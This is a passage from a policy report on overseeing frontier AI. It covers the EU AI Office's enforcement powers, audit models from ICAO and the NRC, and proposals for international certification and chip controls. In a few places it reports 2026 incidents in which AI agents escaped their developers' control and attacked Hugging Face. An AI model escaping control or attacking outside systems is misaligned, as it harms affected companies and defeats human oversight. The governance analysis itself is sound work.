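| 92 | Evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, with access that can extend to source code | The documents must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate systemic risk |
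| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To order risk reduction, the AI Office first needs an evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, a far stronger threat than the $1 million per violation in California's law. Because the AI Office can evaluate models, it can also test a company's conclusions itself, which the FAA did too little of at Boeing.

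The AI Office has weaker powers to find evidence inside a company. The 2026 amendment lets it enter business premises, copy records and question staff when it investigates a system, such as a chatbot, under its sole supervision. It can do this only at premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in the United States. The articles on models don't provide for inspections. The AI Office could run its own tests on a model that a developer gave it, but it would struggle to discover one that the developer had not mentioned.

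### A unit of 36 people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45, which was too few even for a single company. The figures are not directly comparable, since the AI Office has other units and can hire outside experts. But 36 people would find it hard to examine several leading developers' models in depth, particularly if a new model came out every few weeks.

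The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the EU's normal budget negotiations. The amendment also lets the AI Office recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules on AI systems. The AI Office gets that money only after it has done the work, whereas New York's levy will pay for supervision in advance.

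Before August, the AI Office could only ask for access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about another powerful model, Mythos, but had not received a similar offer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the British government's AI Security Institute was the only public authority to have tested Mythos directly. The Commission can now demand access, but it has less experience testing frontier models than the British institute.

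### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but 24 August seems more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and dealt with the requests.

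One set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or joined informal talks on compliance. The AI Office also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful because staff can reveal a model or an incident that a company left out of its answers.

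The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company may decline a "simple" request, and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. But Article 91, which covers models, obliges the developer to answer. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa on finanzen.at, also describes the requests as binding. The title's mild wording may help the Commission keep what one of its officials, in comments to Soares, called a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

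Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. On 9 October she convened the scientific panel, whose 60 members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to discuss incidents in which agents had escaped their developers' control.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said the companies did report incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

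A company cannot report incidents it has not noticed. As with California's count of incidents at OpenAI, the totals will therefore mean little unless the AI Office also asks how thoroughly each company searched and how soon it found each incident.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, criticised the EU for learning of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Civil society groups, including SaferAI, had made a similar appeal before enforcement began. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

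It is unclear whether the Commission has gone beyond requesting information. Punto Informatico reports that it has opened an investigation into both companies. But when Virkkunen described the November questions, she said that information requests always come first and spoke of investigations as a possible next step. A slow start is understandable for a new regulator that expects companies to challenge it in court, but developers may come to expect nothing worse than information requests.

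### Models that are still in testing

The AI Office may also have to prove that the act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. Some legal experts therefore think the act does not apply to these incidents.

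A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico interprets the act differently. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The companies have a good argument based on the wording of the act. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". A developer whose agent breaks into a company is not supplying the model to that company. Article 2(8) brings testing "in real world conditions" back within the act, but the act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

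The Commission has a stronger argument about the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship. The exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market. If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI's duties to reduce its risks and report serious incidents already applied. The Commission could also argue that, given the act's purpose, it would be odd for a law against systemic risk not to cover a model that was causing harm in Europe merely because it was not yet on sale. A court might accept that argument, but doing so would stretch the text.

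Even if the Commission's interpretation prevails, it helps only after a model has escaped. The AI Office would have no clear right to check the test environment beforehand, when a better barrier could prevent the harm. The Code of Practice partly addresses this, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a developer can leave the code. If the EU wants the AI Office to check dangerous models before they go on sale, it probably needs to amend Article 2(8), at least for models above a capability threshold.

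### Local knowledge and central expertise

National authorities have advantages in overseeing many high-risk systems. The harm from a recruitment tool or a hospital's diagnostic software depends on how people use it and on local employment law or medical practice. Ireland has divided the work among fifteen authorities that already know fields such as transport, health and employment. It also planned a national AI office to coordinate them (Technology's Legal Edge, *Ready set regulate Irelands new national AI office and competent authorities*, 2025).

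A law published in October 2026 gives Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency the central role. Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) explains that the agency already receives incident reports from many of the companies it will supervise and holds registers of their suppliers. It can also inspect these companies without warning, so it could spot contradictions between a company's AI records and its other filings much more easily than an official in Brussels could.

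Local knowledge helps much less in supervising a frontier model, because the same model runs in every member state and the hardest questions are about its abilities and how the developer controls it. Giving each of the 27 member states a team of just five would take 135 people, nearly four times as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit has. The act's basic division of work therefore seems right, although the EU has not yet staffed either branch properly.

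Under central supervision, a mistake or delay by the AI Office affects the whole EU. The Office may also face strong political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission also negotiates trade with the US government, so it may be tempted to go easy on the American AI developers it supervises.

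National authorities can act quickly when a central one hesitates. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. After the second 737 MAX crash, several authorities grounded the plane before the FAA did. A national authority that saw a frontier developer's chatbot causing serious harm could still use data protection law, but under the AI Act it would usually have to ask the AI Office and might wait four months for a reply.

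The EU could keep central supervision but let a national authority suspend a system for a few weeks when there is an immediate danger, while the AI Office decides whether to extend or cancel the suspension. Developers would object that one overcautious authority could interrupt their business, so the authority should have to publish its evidence. The AI Office can also appoint experts from national authorities to help with its work on AI systems, if those authorities agree. That would ease its staff shortage, but the states with specialists to lend are likely to be the ones that prepared on time and now need them at home.

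## Aviation and nuclear safety: auditing the regulators below

The EU's AI Act leaves each member state to judge whether its own AI authority has enough money and staff. In aviation and nuclear safety, an outside body makes that judgement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits national aviation authorities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the state governments that regulate many users of radioactive materials, such as hospitals.

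If a state does badly in a review, the NRC can take the work back. ICAO cannot take over a country's aviation authority, so it reports bad results to its other member states, which can then restrict that country's airlines. The proposed International AI Organization would work more like ICAO.

### How ICAO grades a regulator

ICAO divides a country's safety oversight system into eight "critical elements". The table gives the average scores in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which cover the 159 states that had taken part in the programme's current form.

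| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
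| 5. Technical guidance and tools | Procedures, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, with enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

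The seventh element includes supervising people who do safety oversight on the authority's behalf, so it covers arrangements like the FAA's delegation to Boeing. ICAO also insists that a state remains responsible for any oversight it delegates, and still needs enough staff to deal with the body doing the work and process its reports.

Auditors grade the elements using a standard list of "protocol questions". The edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. Each question belongs to one element and to one of eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness or accident investigation. The state has to show that it complies, and auditors mark an answer "not satisfactory" if they cannot get enough evidence. They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft.

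The overall score, called effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If a country answers 483 of 700 applicable questions satisfactorily, its score is 69%, which is also the world average that ICAO reported for 2025. Correcting 35 of its failures would raise the score to 74%, whether the country wrote 35 missing procedures or started 35 kinds of inspection that nobody had been doing.

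ICAO partly corrects for this with two extra scores. One counts only the last three elements, and the other counts only priority questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety. An expert review, ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, also pointed out that some questions tested abilities other than safety oversight and could distort a state's score.

### Rules improve faster than enforcement

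ICAO groups the elements into "establishment" (the first five, including laws, organisations and training) and "implementation" (the last three, including inspections and enforcement). Between 2014 and 2024, the average rose by 9.6 percentage points per element for establishment, but only about 3.7 points for implementation.

Part of the difference may come from how ICAO confirms improvements. It can accept a new law or procedure after reading the documents at its headquarters, but it generally has to visit the country to confirm that inspectors are doing their jobs. A government that wants a better score quickly therefore has a reason to change its laws and procedures first.

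The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, separates the two more strictly. Its assessors give each country one set of grades for technical compliance, meaning how well its laws and institutions match the FATF's 40 recommendations, and another for effectiveness, meaning how far it achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating criminals' assets. Countries generally do better on technical compliance. A parliament can copy a good law within months, but convictions often take many years and require trained investigators, willing prosecutors and banks that report suspicious payments. The FATF doesn't average the two sets, so a country with excellent laws and no convictions can't get a respectable overall grade.

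Some aviation authorities also tailor their guidance to the audit. ICAO found that authorities often write their guidance for inspectors of air traffic services to mirror the audit's protocol questions. Such guidance usually doesn't make clear what the inspector should check or how. An AI authority could do the same if it knew that auditors would ask whether it had a procedure for reviewing safety frameworks, but not whether it had ever used it to reject a framework.

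According to *USOAP Insight* (2026), ICAO trained more than 110 auditors in 2026 to use new questions about safety management. The auditors practised on case studies and learned to distinguish a process that exists formally from one that people apply meaningfully.

This may become harder as regulators start to use AI. In *The Chicago Convention, AI, and State Responsibility*, Serrao imagines an official who approves an AI system's assessment of an aircraft after looking at it for 30 seconds. The official's signature would look the same on file as one given after a careful review. She asks whether ICAO's audit questions need to change so that auditors can tell the two apart.

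### How old the scores can be

ICAO has audited 187 of its member states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. But it has only 114 auditors on its roster and depends on governments to lend it experts. It carried out just 20 audits and other activities in 2025. States postponed another seven that year, compared with ten in the previous three years combined.

Postponing an audit matters because the old score can be badly wrong. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits over ten years. The state's score rose in 50 of them, by an average of 21 points, and fell in the other 39, by an average of 15. Some of these changes may reflect different auditors or revised questions, but a regulator can also lose its best inspectors or its budget. ICAO's audit results currently do not expire, although the official in charge of the programme wants to explore a time limit.

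Scores can also rise without a new audit. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023 and 91.45% after an ICAO visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The visit was a "validation mission", in which experts check whether a state has corrected the problems that earlier auditors found. The higher score shows that Nigeria fixed many known weaknesses, but such a mission is less likely than a full audit to find new ones.

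To discourage delay, ICAO asks states to reimburse its unrecoverable costs if they postpone an audit at short notice. ICAO can also send a state a mandatory request for information. A state that doesn't answer fully and on time can receive a formal finding or, where appropriate, ICAO's most serious warning.

### What a Significant Safety Concern triggers

ICAO calls that warning a Significant Safety Concern. It issues one when a state lets an airline, airport or other organisation keep using a licence or approval even though the organisation doesn't meet the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation.

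ICAO then gives the full technical details to the state's aviation authority and all other member states, so that they can take whatever action they consider necessary. It also names the state on a public website, and the state must report regularly on its progress. Once ICAO has enough information to suggest that the state has solved the problem, it sends a validation mission to check. ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services this way in 2026.

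ICAO doesn't fine the state or ground its airlines. It stresses that the warning concerns the regulator and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. Foreign governments still have good reason to act on the warning, because they can no longer rely on the home regulator to catch unsafe airlines.

### Thailand's lost decade

Thailand had held the top US rating for aviation oversight since 1997, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025). In 2015 an ICAO audit identified a Significant Safety Concern there. Later that year the FAA, which makes its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand from Category 1 to Category 2. The reasons included a shortage of technical officers and problems certifying the transport of hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

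Under Category 2, Thai airlines could not start or expand services to the United States, including through code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights. The rating seems to have influenced other governments too, because The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) reported that regaining Category 1 would let Thai airlines expand in countries such as South Korea.

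Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017. That year its government set a goal of regaining the top US rating, Category 1, by 2018, according to Aviacionaldía's *FAA Restores Thailand's Top Aviation Safety Rating After a Decade* (2025). The FAA began a full reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings that required correction, according to the Thai regulator CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The FAA restored Category 1 on 22 April 2025, seven years later than the government had planned. CAAT and CAPA both date the 36 findings to the reassessment, though some news reports attach them to the original downgrade.

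American assessors still found 36 things to correct seven years after Thailand had satisfied ICAO about its most urgent problem. ICAO had withdrawn a warning about an immediate danger without certifying that the whole system was sound. Governments that treat the end of a warning as proof of overall safety could lift their restrictions too early.

The US restriction may also have put less pressure on Thailand than it appears to, because losing a market is a strong sanction only for companies that want to sell there. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making US flights shortly before the downgrade, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025), and had no immediate plans to resume them in 2025.

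### The sanction comes from other states

Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, countries generally recognise each other's aviation certificates, so an aircraft can fly abroad without a new inspection in every country. Serrao notes that this recognition rests on trust. Governments can use an ICAO audit to check whether that trust is justified, but they decide how to respond to the findings. In 2025 a committee of ICAO's assembly recommended a resolution urging states to check that every foreign airline entering their territory "receives adequate oversight from its own State", and to act when necessary (ICAO, *Report of the Technical Commission*, 2025).

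The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines. In June 2026 it contained 154, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Only six were banned for their own serious safety deficiencies, and another 22 held Russian certificates. The other 126, about four-fifths of the list, were banned because they held certificates from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission considered inadequate.

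The ban can be unfair to a well-run airline in a badly regulated country. But the Commission cannot easily tell which airlines are well run if nobody has inspected them properly at home. The ban also gives the safer airlines a reason to press their government for a stronger regulator, when they might otherwise prefer a weak one.

Relying on other states has two drawbacks. A large country can ignore a warning about a small one if it has nothing at stake, or overlook the failings of an ally. It might also restrict foreign airlines partly to protect its own. ICAO's shared standards limit this protectionism, because a government that bans airlines from a country with a high score will find it harder to claim it did so for safety. Anyone can look up the scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare them with the world average.

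### Whether better scores mean fewer accidents

ICAO offers only weak evidence that its audits improve safety. The triennial report compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number that would have occurred if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level it reached between 1975 and 1999. Fatal accidents fell well below this projection after the programme began in 1999. ICAO credits the fall to the audits, better technology and other measures together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

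A stronger test would compare accident rates in countries with high scores and otherwise similar countries with low ones. Rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better airports as well as better-funded regulators, so researchers would have to allow for these differences. They would also need many years of data. Airlines had four fatal accidents in about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, so almost every country had none, whatever its score.

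This test would be even harder for AI regulators. Catastrophes would be too rare to compare, and the number of lesser incidents found depends partly on how hard each developer looks for them.

### How American states take over nuclear regulation

The NRC regulates civilian nuclear power plants in the United States directly, but it delegates much of its other oversight to states, including that of radioactive materials hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to inspect welds. Under section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, a state's governor must first certify that the state has an adequate programme for controlling radiation hazards, and the NRC's commissioners must then find the programme compatible with their own. The NRC then gives up its authority over these users and the state takes on the responsibility (NRC, 2017). By March 2023, 39 states had signed an agreement to do this and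 three more had said they intended to apply (NRC, 2023).

This transfers more power than the FAA's delegation to Boeing, because a state with an agreement issues licences in its own name. The NRC can still review the state and, if necessary, end the agreement.

Teams that include staff from other states with agreements carry out the reviews. The NRC lists five performance indicators that apply to every programme:

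- technical staffing and training;
- the status of the inspection programme;
- the technical quality of inspections;
- the technical quality of licensing decisions;
- the technical quality of the response to incidents and allegations.

Other indicators cover legislation and specialised work such as low-level waste disposal. The team grades each indicator as satisfactory, satisfactory but needing improvement, or unsatisfactory. Three of the five general indicators concern how well the state did the work, so a state that carried out every inspection on time but missed obvious hazards should get a poor grade. Reviewers who checked only whether the state had an inspection programme could miss that failure.

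Reviewers from other states know the work from their own jobs and can take good ideas back to their own programmes. But they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues who could later review them. The NRC limits this risk by having a management board consider the team's recommendations. It also applies the same indicators, except the one on legislation, to its own materials programme. This should make the states more willing to accept criticism.

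The review leads to overall findings on whether the state's programme is adequate to protect public health and safety and whether it is compatible with the NRC's. The adequacy finding has a middle grade, "adequate, but needs improvement". A programme could be adequate but incompatible if, for example, it protected the state's own residents well under rules that conflicted with those of neighbouring states.

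The time until the next review depends partly on the results. In NRC's April 2023 table, *Summary of National Materials Programs' Performance Indicators Findings*, Massachusetts had satisfactory grades on everything in 2022 and was not due for another review until 2027. Mississippi, which had the worst grades of any state in that part of the table, had to be reviewed again after a year.

### Mississippi's probation

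The NRC can respond to a weak state programme in steps. The NRC's *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2004) refers to separate procedures for monitoring, heightened oversight, probation, suspension and termination. The first two involve closer contact between the NRC and the state. Probation is a public sanction that the commissioners must approve. The NRC takes back its authority under suspension or termination.

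Mississippi reached the third step after its 2022 review. The team found the state's performance unsatisfactory on four of six indicators and in need of improvement on the other two. It recommended probation, and the management board agreed after two meetings, according to a timeline from the Organization of Agreement States. The commissioners then approved it. The overall finding was that Mississippi's programme was adequate but needed improvement, and was not compatible with the NRC's. When it announced the probation, the NRC said the weaknesses posed no immediate risk to the public.

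Mississippi drew up an improvement plan, and monthly meetings to review it began in July 2022. The next team visited in early 2023 and found significant improvements in inspections, licensing, staff training and the handling of incidents. The programme still needed improvement but was now compatible. The NRC (2023) ended the probation but kept Mississippi under heightened oversight, one level below probation.

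The process took little more than a year, while Thailand needed ten years to regain its US rating. The cases differ greatly in scale, but the NRC also had a simpler task. It reviewed Mississippi, decided on the sanction and checked the corrections under one set of criteria, whereas Thailand had to satisfy ICAO and the FAA separately.

The NRC's threat to take the work back is also believable because it still does this kind of work itself. When 39 agreements were in force, the NRC directly regulated materials users in the other 11 states, so it had inspectors and licensing staff with the necessary experience. Each new agreement leaves it with less of this experience. A government that delegated all its AI oversight to private auditors or local authorities could have the legal power to take the work back but no staff who could do it. To avoid this, it could supervise a few developers directly,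 or have its own staff regularly run some evaluations.

### Where a state must copy and where it may choose

States don't have to copy every federal rule to be found compatible. The NRC assigns each part of its programme to a category that determines how much freedom the states have.

| Category | What the state must do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adopt an essentially identical rule | Basic radiation protection standards, such as dose limits, and scientific definitions |
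| B | Adopt an essentially identical rule | Matters with significant direct effects across state lines, such as transport |
| C | Achieve the rule's essential objectives, with the freedom to be stricter | Matters where a missing or conflicting rule would disrupt regulation nationally |
| D | Nothing, for the purpose of compatibility | Matters where differences between states do little harm |
| NRC | Leave the matter to the NRC | Powers that the law reserves to the federal government |

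Another label, "health and safety", marks rules that are not required for compatibility but whose essential objectives a state should still adopt to protect people.

These categories settle in advance much of what federal and state officials would otherwise argue about in each review. A state that wants a different rule has to show that the subject belongs in a different category, rather than appeal to local conditions in general.

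Congress could use the same method if it passed a law on frontier AI and left states to apply it. The definition of a safety incident would belong in Category A, because nobody can compare incident counts if the states count different things. Reporting deadlines could go in Category C, which would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal limit were 15 days. Each state could choose which of its offices receives the reports. The level of risk at which a developer must stop would be the hardest subject to place. A stricter threshold in one state would in practice apply nationwide, which is a reason to put it in Category B, but that would also prevent a cautious state from making up for a weak federal standard.

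### What an auditor of AI regulators would lack

ICAO and the NRC can compare regulators because the standards change slowly. ICAO bases its protocol questions on standards that governments have already agreed, and it gave states more than eight months to prepare for the 2024 edition. Massachusetts could go five years between reviews because inspecting a hospital's radiation equipment is much the same job in 2027 as in 2022. Frontier AI has no settled methods, so an auditor might mistakenly mark a regulator down for its choice of test.

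Both systems also depend on having many similar cases. An aviation authority makes many licensing decisions, so an auditor can read a sample and see whether they are consistent. An AI authority may supervise only one or two frontier developers and make a handful of important decisions a year, too few to compare this way. Planted flaws could help here, as they could with private auditors. Whoever audits the authorities could give several of them the same invented safety file, containing a serious flaw, and compare their responses.

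ICAO and the NRC borrow reviewers for their audits from the authorities they review, which works because those authorities have employed inspectors for decades. Even so, 34 of ICAO's 114 auditors are 60 or older, and ICAO has been looking for new ones. In AI, the authorities that would have to lend reviewers are still trying to hire their first specialists.

Governments would therefore learn more from an early audit of AI regulators about how the regulators are set up than about how well they enforce the rules. The audit could check whether an authority exists, whether it has technical staff and whether the law gives those staff access to developers' models and records. In November 2026, six EU member states would have failed the first check.

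## Proposals to certify national AI oversight internationally

No international body audits national AI regulators in the way that ICAO audits aviation authorities. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed creating one, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify a state's system of AI oversight rather than individual companies or models, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Certified states would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

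Political leaders made two joint appeals for stronger international checks on frontier AI in late 2026. Neither appeal created a body that can audit a state, and the United States and China did not sign either one.

### How the International AI Organization would work

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators and AI companies. It would need the companies' technical knowledge, although Trager and colleagues warn that industry can capture the bodies that set its standards. States could choose their own legal methods for meeting the standards. As one possibility, the proposal sketches three kinds of licence that every state would have to require:

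- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to train and release a model above a threshold such as 10^24 computing operations. It would tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware.
- **Companies.** A developer of large models would have to show that it had good security and had followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

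An audit would check whether a state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also grade results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for countries' efforts against money laundering.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Its board would include states with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. It could also reserve seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. These states might not join without that influence.

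A state could also ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while keeping the power to punish them. This would suit small countries with few specialists, such as Estonia. But when the IAIO certified that state, it would be assessing its own monitoring. Trager and colleagues suggest that such states might cost less to certify, which could tempt the IAIO to examine them less closely. A separate team, or reviewers from other states, should do these assessments.

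### A regulator without access to internal models

Suppose a state has copied every IAIO standard into its law, including a power to test any large model. Its only frontier developer lets officials test models just before release but refuses to show them the models its own staff use. The regulator has not taken the developer to court because the government fears the company will move abroad.

A good audit could find this. The auditors could ask for the regulator's test results on the developer's last five models and compare the test dates with the dates when staff began using each model. They could also interview inspectors privately and ask to see requests the developer refused. If the IAIO followed ICAO's practice, the state would have to prove that its regulator had access, so missing records would count against the state.

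A single overall score could still hide the problem. If three of 100 audit questions concerned access to internal models, the state could fail all three and score 97%. The IAIO would do better to make access a condition of certification.

The auditors would have much more trouble detecting a model that the developer had never mentioned to the regulator, because the regulator's files would look complete. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are, which would give auditors some independent evidence. If a developer owned 100,000 chips and its declared work accounted for only 60,000, the auditors could ask about the rest. The gap would not prove that a hidden model existed, because the other 40,000 chips might be idle or running small experiments. Someone would also have to test any hidden model to find out whether it was dangerous.

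California's officials and the EU's AI Office would both struggle with this audit, because neither has a clear right to test a model that is not yet on the market.

### Trade bans as the penalty

Members of the IAIO, which could not fine states, would ban imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to those states. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and a strong version, in which a country must write them into law before it can be certified.

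The strong version is meant to solve a collective action problem. Suppose 30 states have joined, and one large member stops enforcing the standards. The other 29 would all benefit if somebody punished it, but any state that did so would lose trade and risk retaliation. Each would prefer to leave that to the others, so perhaps nobody would act.

If all 29 already had the bans in their laws, the restrictions would apply once the IAIO withdrew the offender's certificate. Any government that wanted to spare the offender would then have to act, either by changing its own law and risking its own certificate or by persuading other members to change the rules.

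Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims, and they say compulsory enforcement has worked in parts of international shipping. But they accept that the strong version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

Automatic bans would also put more pressure on the auditors. A government that could not stop its trading partners from applying a ban would try to stop the IAIO from withdrawing the certificate. ICAO's auditors probably face less of this pressure, because other governments can decide for themselves how to respond to the findings.

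The import ban would be hard to apply in its broadest form, which covers any product that a company developed with AI from an uncertified state, because a customs officer cannot see which model helped to design a car. Software also crosses borders without passing through a port, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to evolve to cover it. A ban on the AI models and services themselves would be easier to enforce, although people could still download freely published models.

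### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise national rules, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that did not comply with the agency's standards. The plan centres on chips because they are easier to control than software. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not follow IAEA safeguards.

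| | International AI Organization | International AI Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of checks | A state's law and regulator | Companies and data centres |
| Visits to developers | If their state asks for them | Eventually, through inspections of data centres |
| Main penalty for a state | Loss of trade in AI products, and possibly chips | Loss of the most advanced chips |
| Likely first members | Any willing group of states | The United States and its allies |

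Belfield describes the first difference as a spectrum, since his agency would also compare national rules and the IAIO could monitor some companies.

The chip agreement would need only a few participants at first. Many steps in the supply chain each depend on one to three companies, and these companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A register of chips could start with reports from six companies. Stockpiling chips would not protect a banned state for long, because new generations soon make older ones uncompetitive.

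Belfield's agency could do more than the IAIO to find models that developers hide. One method he describes sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the method could help find a hidden model without showing whether the model was safe.

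Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. The IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, by his count thirteen years after its founding. His plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power. If developers could train frontier models on far fewer chips, or spread the training across many small sites, chip controls would be less effective.

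He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could seem unfair to the countries it disadvantaged. He also thinks China would probably not join, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency would then lack reliable information about Chinese developers, and its members might resist strict rules that their main competitor did not have to follow.

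### Whether a leading state could fail

Both plans work best against states that need something from the members. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, members would have to stop importing products that relied on American AI, which could hurt them at least as much as it hurt American companies. The threat of a chip ban would also be weak, because the United States leads the existing chip controls.

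The United States might well fail a strict audit of its AI oversight. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to let a federal regulator test their models, and the White House Accord was voluntary.

If leading states refuse to join, Trager and colleagues would start without them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin and use their trade policies to attract others. That could work if the first members included the United States or another very large market. A group of small countries would have little to offer others, and its members would lose a lot by banning American AI.

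Lenient audits may be a greater danger than refusal, since other countries would learn very little from a certificate that the United States could never lose. Trager and colleagues offer some protection against this, saying that a permanent secretariat independent of the member states makes an organisation more credible, and that states could run their own audits of other countries, as the American aviation regulator does. But the reserved board seats they suggest would give the leading states influence over the people who judge them. The IAIO could limit this by barring board members from decisions about their own country and publishing every audit's findings, so that other governments could see when a state had kept a certificate it did not deserve.

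### Secrets and unsettled standards

States might use the IAIO to learn how their rivals build powerful models. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. Their main safeguard is to let national regulators examine the leading companies, so that international staff see much less of the technology.

This protects secrets but weakens the audit, because auditors need to see at least some of what the regulator saw to judge whether it reviewed a model well. They could read files in the regulator's office without taking copies. They could also test the regulator's judgement with the invented safety file suggested in the previous section, which would not expose a real company's technology.

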